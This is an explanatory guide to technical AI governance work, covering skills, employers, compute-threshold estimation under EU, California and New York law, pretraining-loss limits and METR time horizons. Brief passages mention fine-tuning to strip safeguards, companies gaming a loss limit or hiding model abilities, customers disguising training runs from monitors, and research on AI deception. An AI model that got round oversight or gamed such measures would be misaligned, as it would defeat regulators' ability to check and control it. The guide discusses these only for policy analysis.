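# Skills for technical AI governance roles: quantitative grounding, machine learning knowledge and explaining technical concepts to policymakers

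## What technical AI governance work is

AI governance is the work of deciding what rules the makers and users of artificial intelligence should follow, and putting those rules into practice. Much of it is law, economics or politics, but some of it depends on knowing how engineers build, measure and secure AI systems. People in the field call this part technical AI governance. Whether it requires programming, or even training a model, depends on the job. Someone who tests new models for a government writes or directs code most days, while someone who explains the test results to a minister may write none but has to know what the tests measured and how they could have gone wrong.

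*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines the field broadly as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". By "technical" they mean the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and neighbouring fields. They mostly exclude work whose direct aim is to make AI systems safer, which they count as AI safety research. For example, a method that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests more reliably would be safety research, while a method that lets an inspector check the company's claims about those refusals would be technical governance. The two categories overlap, however, and Reuel and colleagues include research on models that resist malicious modification because such models could give governments more options for preventing misuse.

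An earlier essay, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, used a broader definition that included work that "draws heavily on technical expertise" and helps governance measures succeed. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about careers because many jobs consist of using technical analysis that other people produced.

### Models, training and compute

A *model* is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or sound as numbers and returns a prediction. The prediction depends on adjustable numbers inside the model called *parameters*, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. *Training* is the search for good parameter values. To train a language model, a program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that would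 have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The text is split into *tokens*, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and training datasets now contain trillions of them. One collection of English text that Reuel and colleagues cite for scale fills 45 terabytes.

When training ends, the numbers the model has learned are stored in files. These numbers are called the *weights*, a term used almost interchangeably with *parameters*. Running the model requires the weights, so a thief who copies the files gets the product of the training without paying for it.

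*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s looks similar but is a rate, the number of these operations a chip can do per second. The difference is like that between miles and miles per hour, and confusing the two can make a rule meaningless. A limit on FLOP/s restricts how fast a chip may be. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which a law applies to a model or its developer, regardless of how fast the chips were.

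*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and others who have the model's weights can use it to remove safeguards. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It might be a scored set of hacking exercises or many attempts to get the model to give forbidden advice.

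### What the technical work is for

Reuel and colleagues write that technical work can help governance in three ways. It can identify where someone needs to intervene, inform the choice between options, and enhance the options by supplying the means to enforce them.

Identifying where governments may need to act often involves following a trend line. Heim (2025), in *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, recalls that his career in the field began when he looked at how much compute developers used to train AI systems and found that it was doubling every six months, which is a factor of four in a year and about a thousand in five years. He concluded that governments might want to do something about it. Some jobs consist mainly of this kind of analysis. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for staff to enforce the European Union's AI Act, includes a profile for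 experts in foresight and quantitative analysis, who forecast AI capabilities, follow their adoption and work through scenarios.

Once somebody wants to act on AI, technical experts can inform the choice of policy. A government might make developers register their models or only make them disclose certain facts, and which works better can depend on technical details that few legislators know. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) uses compute thresholds to show how experts and policymakers should work together. The experts propose several ways of counting a model's training compute. The policymakers see that some of these would cover far more developers than they intended and explain that they want to cover only a handful of models, so the experts revise the methods. Bucknall emphasises this two-way exchange because people too often, in Bucknall's view, picture expertise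 flowing only into policy. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Technical Governance Researcher* page lists a job of this kind, in which a researcher analyses AI policies, standards and governance proposals.

Many of the tools needed for enforcement do not exist yet. Outside auditors often have only black-box access to a model, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot look at its weights. Better methods for testing under that restriction would make safety requirements easier to enforce. The European Commission is recruiting technology specialists to build such methods and run the evaluations. Other engineers work on hardware, such as ways to verify which country a chip is in.

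Reuel and colleagues describe many of the tools in their catalogue as speculative. They also expect some governance problems, such as which countries get a say in international decisions, to have mainly non-technical solutions.

### Who employs people to do it

Of the places that do this work, government testing institutes are the most like laboratories. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, tests leading models before and after release and briefs officials in Britain and allied countries. It employs more than 100 technical staff, alongside teams for policy, operations and strategy. Geoffrey Irving, its research director and then its chief scientist, describes his time there in *Reflections on AISI*. At the start, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The other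 20% covered everything else, from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, the proportions had reversed. He also attended meetings with lawyers, civil servants and policy staff, and within days of arriving he was checking the technical details in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges by AI companies. A junior researcher presumably spends more time on testing and less with senior officials.

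The American counterpart is a centre in the Commerce Department. NIST, the US standards agency, advertised a post there for a specialist to assess AI models and design scientifically sound evaluations, and listed guidelines, software tools, research papers and workshops among the centre's products. The centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

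Regulators also test models, but as part of building a case. The European AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It can also interview company staff (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Three weeks after gaining these powers, it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most consequential ones, got additional questions. According to the European Commission's description of the work, technology specialists write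 the questions and judge the replies in case teams with legal officers, while operations staff track the correspondence, chase missed deadlines and prepare briefings. So one person in the unit might spend a week running a benchmark, another arguing over whether a company's answer amounts to an infringement, and another chasing late replies.

Export-control offices decide which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. The US office is the Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department. Its engineers analyse the specifications of computing chips, process licence applications, write reports on how a technology could be misused and represent the bureau in meetings with other agencies. If a company wants to ship servers abroad, for example, an engineer works out whether the chips inside exceed the limits in the regulations and what the buyer could do with them. According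 to USAJOBS, an export policy analyst handles cases referred for senior review and coordinates the agencies involved.

Legislative staff do much less calculation. A legislator's aide drafts and amends bills, prepares questions for hearings and writes short briefings, usually on several subjects besides AI. In May 2025, one bill before the US Congress dealt with verifying the location of AI chips. An aide working on such a bill needs to find out whether a chip can report its location and whether its owner could fake the report. The aide will probably call experts and then have to decide which of them to believe.

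Many of those people work at think tanks. At RAND, a US research organisation, Heim estimated the number and quality of AI chips that the United States and China each produce, and compared how easily each could supply new data centres with electricity. He and colleagues also published a database of more than 700 supercomputers. The rest of such a job is writing and briefing, sometimes at short notice.

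The best guide to work at outside evaluators and AI companies is 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a 2026 review by a career advice organisation, though it describes the organisations better than the daily work. METR checks whether models have dangerous capabilities before companies deploy them, and Apollo Research studies deception and related behaviour. The difficulties Bucknall lists for this kind of testing suggest how evaluators spend their time: making sure a test measures what it is supposed to measure, repeating it often enough for the result to be meaningful, paying for the repetitions, and getting sufficient access to the model. Inside the AI companies, security teams protect the weights and evaluation teams test new models. Policy teams deal with governments, which in Europe since August 2026 has included answering the regulator's questions with figures that only the company's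 engineers can supply.

### Four skills and three levels of machine learning knowledge

80,000 Hours names four skills for "pretty much any technical governance role". Three are quantitative skill, enough understanding of how AI works to follow research papers, and programming, especially for machine learning (ML), the methods by which computers learn from data. The fourth is the ability to explain technical topics to people without a technical background, such as a senator's aide who needs to know why model weights are hard to secure.

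The 80,000 Hours review says that people in these roles don't need to be able to train a leading model from scratch. It is less consistent about programming, which it lists for nearly every role while also saying that people with substantial skills in other relevant areas can do some of the jobs with much less technical depth. It says that explaining things clearly often matters more than being at the research frontier, and that political and bureaucratic skills matter as much as technical ones in policy roles. 80,000 Hours believes the field is short of people and wants more to enter it, so its review may slightly understate the entry requirements.

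"Understanding of how AI works" can also mean very different things, so it helps to split it into three levels.

*ML literacy* is knowing enough about how developers build and test modern models to follow a research paper and question its claims. It doesn't require writing code. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a strong model trained on only about 2,000 chips, when the head of OpenAI had spoken of having 100,000. Many people concluded that compute no longer mattered and that export controls on chips had become pointless, which Heim considers wrong. A reader with ML literacy would first ask whether the two figures are comparable, since the number of chips used in one training run is different from the number a company owns. A reader without it wouldn't know to ask, and would have to choose which expert to trust.

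*Working ML skill* means being able to write or direct code that runs, fine-tunes or tests a model, and to tell when the result is wrong. If a model scores zero on a test of hacking ability, someone with only ML literacy can ask whether the test was fair, while someone with working skill can open the run's records, discover that the scoring program rejected correct answers because of a stray character, fix the program and rerun the test.

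*Research-level ML skill* is the ability to design new experiments or methods that specialists accept. One open problem in Reuel and colleagues' catalogue is how a data centre could tell that a customer is training a large model without looking at the customer's private data, even if the customer tries to disguise the training. No existing program does this reliably, so working skill is not enough. Somebody has to invent a method and show that it works against people trying to fool it.

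These levels measure only knowledge of machine learning. An engineer at an export-control office may know far more about chips than AI researchers do without ever having trained a model. Quantitative grounding, meaning ease with orders of magnitude, estimates, uncertainty and basic statistics, also varies independently of machine learning knowledge. For example, someone can work out what a six-month doubling time implies without writing code.

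The evidence on how much of each skill a given role needs is patchy. Working through a typical task, such as checking a compute threshold or reading an evaluation, shows what knowledge the task requires, but not how often people in the job do it. Histories of policies that depended on a technical detail show how much harm a mistake can do, though people mostly write down the dramatic cases. Job advertisements list what employers ask for, which may be more than they accept. Surveys and interviews with people who hire are better evidence of actual hiring decisions, but they rely on memory and candour. Staff lists show who got the jobs, but not how well they do them. Experiments on policymakers come closest to testing whether a good explanation changes what officials understand or decide, though the results may not apply to a subject as technical as AI.

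## What it takes to work out and explain a compute threshold

A legislator's aide who asks about a compute threshold usually wants to know which models it covers and whether it is set at the right level. To answer, an analyst has to find the current rule, estimate how much compute particular models used, and know what the estimate leaves out. Almost none of this involves code, but at several points a small misunderstanding changes the estimate by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to change whether the law covers a model.

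### The rules as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has two lines. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP it may count as presenting systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties. (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the higher line is a hundred times the lower one.)

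The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, which creates only a presumption. A developer that crosses it must notify the AI Office without delay but can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can also put a model there for other reasons. The lower threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, so officials can change it more easily. They raised it during drafting, from 10^22 in the working paper to 10^23 in the final text of July 2025, as a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), shows. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

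California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has one compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). (Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts.) A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

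New York's RAISE Act is the law that an analyst working from memory is most likely to get wrong. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version uses California's definition (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* compares the two), so a briefing based on the December 2025 text would describe a cost test that no longer exists.

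Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, California published recommendations for much stricter rules, including baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes these as next steps. They are only proposals, so SB 53's definition stands until the legislature changes it.

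### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

If a developer has published how large a model is and how much text it learned from, anyone can estimate the training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic, whose training figures are now central to the argument over California's threshold.

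The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. When the model processes a token, the program multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. After comparing the model's prediction with the real next token, the program works backwards through the model to find which changes would have reduced the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter. Two work out how the parameter should change, and two pass the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

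This is an approximation. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, and a few smaller items. It also depends on how operations are counted, because some engineers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Mixing the two conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

Meta has published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

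6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a bit more than a third of California's threshold. Meta's figure is also 3.8 × 10^25.

The formula also shows the effect of the Commission's decision to raise the lower threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. A model with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. Many small models have been trained on two trillion tokens, but far fewer on 17 trillion.

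The letter N causes more trouble than the arithmetic. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so it sounds more than twice as large as Llama 3.1 405B. But it is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and for each token a small routing component picks a handful of them. Only about 32 billion parameters do any work on a given token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

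6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

So it took less than a tenth of the compute of the Llama model, and about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. An analyst who put the full trillion parameters into the formula would get 9.3 × 10^25 and wrongly tell the aide that the model is at about nine times the threshold. Someone could make this mistake even if they did the multiplication perfectly. To avoid it, they need to have read enough about how modern models work to look for the phrase "active parameters".

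Most leading companies publish neither N nor D, so outsiders have to guess. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had inferred from prices and likely profit margins that models in Anthropic's Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and had trained on about 120 tokens per parameter. The formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for that guess, three times California's threshold. After Anthropic released new information in December 2026, he changed his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The formula then gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Neither figure is unreasonable, but a legislator would need to know that the best available outside estimate fell by a factor of four in one afternoon.

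### Estimating compute from chips and time

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × seconds of running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could do in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. About 40% is typical for a large, well-run training job, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

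Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision developers then commonly used. A month of 30 days has about 2.6 million seconds. For 100,000 of these chips:

10^5 × (2.6 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

California's threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100-class chips running for a month, or 25,000 running for four months, since the law counts only total compute.

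Peak speed is easy to get wrong. Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 features a figure twice as high as the one that usually applies to training, because it assumes that half of the numbers in the calculation are zero in a particular pattern. Chips also run faster when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. SB 53's wording doesn't distinguish between operations by precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold in about half the time on the same chips. Nesov's original estimate for Opus was in 8-bit operations, and he revised it partly because Anthropic may have used 16-bit arithmetic.

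Where both kinds of data exist, one estimate can be used to check the other. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is about a sixth more than the figure from parameters and tokens, which is close for two such rough methods. Restarts after hardware failures might explain some of the gap.

A rough estimate is less useful when the model is near a threshold. If utilisation in the 100,000-chip example were 30% instead of 40%, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10^26. An outside analyst usually can't narrow utilisation down further than that. Such a model may or may not be above the threshold, and only the developer's records can settle it.

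The chip-time method can also be used to estimate cost. The run in the example uses 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set conditions on both compute and cost. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, its definition required 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. At 2024 prices, the two conditions would have covered roughly the same models. But computing gets cheaper, and once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the cost condition would have started to exempt models that met the compute condition. New York's original act would have had the same problem.

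### What the number leaves out

Even a perfect count of training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, for several reasons.

Developers keep getting more out of the same compute through better data, model designs and training methods. Nesov guesses that the improvements that became available in 2026 reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three. If he is right, a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train before those improvements would take 10^26 with them. A legislator who wanted to keep covering models of that ability would have to lower the threshold to a third of its old value, and to a ninth after another improvement of the same size.

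Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. But they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. SB 53 includes this kind of training in the total, but outside estimates usually leave it out because developers seldom publish how much of it they did. It also needs a different calculation, since the model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from some of them, at about six.

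Fine-tuning, including the kind that removes safeguards, adds little to a model's total training compute. Training Llama 3.1 405B on ten billion more tokens would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original run. Lawmakers have tried different ways of deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 1047 set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. The European Commission declined to give an exhaustive method, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes, but its main numerical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, some 500 times the compute in the ten-billion-token example.

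Distillation lets a developer pass much of a large model's ability to a small one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of a stronger model's output takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the EU's lower threshold. The formula has no term for the compute used to train the stronger model.

Finally, many models now give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, and none of these thresholds includes the compute used to run a model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. At that rate, Kimi K2's users would together have to generate about 46 trillion tokens before running the model had used as much compute as training it. But one user with a large budget can get noticeably better results from a model with no change in its training compute.

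### Most Claude models fall below California's line

These were mostly theoretical worries until 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The post is mainly about another measure, but it also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The news site Radar Digital led with that line in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to backslashN, Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less" and later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The models below 10^26 FLOP include some that were the most capable available when they came out.

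The effect on SB 53 depends on whether a duty attaches to a model or to a company. A model under 10^26 isn't a "frontier model", however capable it is, so the law's requirement to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model doesn't apply to it. But Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" allows for such a model, and Nesov reads the statement as consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. So the law probably still covers the company, though not most of its releases. It wouldn't apply to a rival that matched those releases but never crossed the threshold, even if that rival had billions in revenue.

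New York will have the same gap from January because it uses the same definition. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and Kaplan's statement doesn't establish whether the models are above it. "Under 10^26" could describe a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the EU threshold, or one trained with 5 × 10^24, half of it. Meta had already trained a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so most of the leading Claude models seem likely to be above 10^25, but this is a guess.

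Anthropic has plenty of computing power. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between 1% and 2% of that. The rest presumably goes on experiments, other training runs and serving customers. A law that applies to each model separately doesn't take this overall spending into account.

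The statement also matters for proposals that go beyond current law, such as plans for an international agreement to slow AI development. Some of these plans rely on inspectors monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN, an anonymous LessWrong user, worries that if frontier models need so little compute, clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and he estimates that a model like the first version of Fable would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods. Both rely on guesses about unpublished figures.

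### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Two weeks before Kaplan's post, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it.

For each token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, an evaluator takes text that was not in the model's training data, finds the probability the model gave to each token that came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it gave each one a probability of one half. *Perplexity* is the same information on another scale. A loss of about 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between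 two equally likely tokens at every step.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

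Loss is attractive as a measure because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, the compute figure falls but the loss stays the same.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to collaborate on shared measures, but he objects to using it to set a limit. He argues that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes current models capable. A limit on loss would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's own data support his point that loss misses much of a model's capability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4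 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable to anyone who has used both.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model wrongly looks better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem, and an independent body could supply a shared test text.

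Companies could also game the measure, even with a shared test text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would pass any limit. An auditor would catch this immediately, but there are probably subtler versions. Finding them would mean reading the company's training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, particularly if it came with limits on unused improvements in method, which a company could otherwise stockpile and apply all at once.

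The choice between the two measures makes a considerable difference to whom a regulator needs to hire. Someone with a calculator and a few published figures can roughly check a compute threshold, but checking a loss limit requires access to the model and people with at least working ML skill.

### Thresholds as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can work out whether a model will cross it before training starts, because the chips have to be booked in advance. An inspector can then compare the developer's claim with the number of chips and the electricity they use. Nobody can measure a model's loss or behaviour until at least part of the training is done. A threshold also takes little work to apply, and it spares a university group or a small company from having to prove that its model is harmless. If a developer that crosses the threshold only has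 to tell a regulator and run some tests, a false alarm puts little burden on the developer.

Missing a model is the more serious error, and according to Kaplan, a threshold of 10^26 now misses most of what one of the leading companies releases. Legislators can lower the threshold, but any threshold suited to the methods of 2026 will be too high again in a year or two, and each cut brings in older, weaker models that used a lot of compute. SB 53 allows for some of this, since California's Department of Technology can advise the legislature on redefining who is covered (California State Assembly). Europe has more flexibility because the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. Legislators could also place more duties on companies and fewer on individual models, so that a company's total spending or revenue would matter more than how it divides its compute between training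 runs.

On balance, the threshold still looks useful for deciding who has to report to a regulator, though it's a poor way to decide which models are safe. Its usefulness for reporting depends on somebody reviewing the number every year and on the law having other criteria for deciding who it covers.

### Explaining it to an aide

An explanation for a legislator's aide needs only a fraction of this. Here is one for an aide in California who has to advise on whether to amend the law:

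> SB 53 covers AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. That is a one followed by 26 zeros, or about what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a month. The total includes later rounds of training and doesn't depend on the speed of the chips or the size of the finished model. A company can therefore tell before it starts training whether the law will apply. But training methods keep improving, so companies can now build very capable models with less calculation. Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 were below the threshold. The company is probably still covered because of its largest models, but the reporting rules don't apply to the smaller ones. To cover those, your member would need a lower threshold or a second test based on what a model can do.

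The explanation contains no formulas and doesn't use the word FLOP. It gives the number of chips because people judge very large numbers badly. It uses "probably" once, where the analyst doesn't know. It ends with the choice the legislator has to make, which the aide would otherwise have to work out alone.

Published explanations are not always this careful. *What is California's AI safety law*, from the US think tank Brookings, states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold because it is "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" means a factor of a thousand or more. Llama 3.1 405B was already within a factor of 2.6 of the threshold in 2024. At the growth rate Heim found, closing a thousandfold gap takes five years, while closing a gap of 2.6 takes about eight months. An aide who believed the article would conclude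 that the law had no practical effect and wouldn't have any for years.

The other common mistake is to present the threshold as a safety limit, with dangerous models above it and safe ones below. Nobody derived 10^26 from a test of what models do at that scale. A model far below the line can be dangerous if someone has fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards, and one far above it may be harmless. The safety-limit explanation is attractive because it is short and gives the number an obvious purpose, but a legislator who hears it will probably stop asking about models under the line, which in 2026 include most Claude models.

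An analyst could do nearly all of the work in this example with a calculator and some reading. Only someone checking a developer's figures with internal access would need to code.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Finding the definition in force and its start date | Careful legal reading |
| Multiplying out 6 × N × D | Arithmetic with powers of ten |
| Using active instead of total parameters | ML literacy |
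| Converting 10^26 into chips and months | Arithmetic, and some knowledge of chip specifications |
| Seeing that an estimate near the line settles nothing | Quantitative grounding |
| Knowing what reinforcement learning and distillation do to the figure | ML literacy |
| Working out which duties Kaplan's statement affects | ML literacy and legal reading |
| Writing the explanation for the aide | Translation, and knowing what the aide has to decide |
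| Checking a developer's compute total against its training records | Working ML skill, including code |
| Checking whether a company has gamed a loss figure | Working ML skill, and research-level skill for subtle cases |

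## What it takes to read a model evaluation

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so governments and companies also test models directly. Many officials have to act on reports of these tests, though few run the tests themselves. They rely on an adviser to explain what the testers did and how much the score shows about the model.

The most quoted results are probably the "time horizons" that METR publishes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an AI system can work unattended for 27 hours, though people who hear the figure for the first time often assume so. An adviser who makes this mistake will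 mislead the minister about what AI can take over.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The 27 hours refer to how long a skilled person would need for a task, which serves as a measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to compare AI ability with human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

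To find the horizon, METR first pays people to do the tasks and records how long the successful attempts took. It combines the times with a geometric mean, which for two people who took one hour and four hours is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. (The ordinary average would be two and a half.) Then it runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as:

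ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the probability that the model succeeds, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. The number α is generally higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 27-hour horizon has even odds on a 27-hour task, 2 to 1 at 13.5 hours and 4 to 1 at just under 7 hours. For 98% reliability, or odds of 49 to 1, its user would have to stick to tasks of about half an hour. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but the reliable range is always shorter than the horizon. A January note from METR (2026), written by one of the measure's main developers, lists confusing the two among the common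 misunderstandings. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. METR can't yet measure horizons at 99%, which would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An adviser should therefore ask which tasks the model failed, since it will probably fail similar ones again.

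The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with a clear test of success. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

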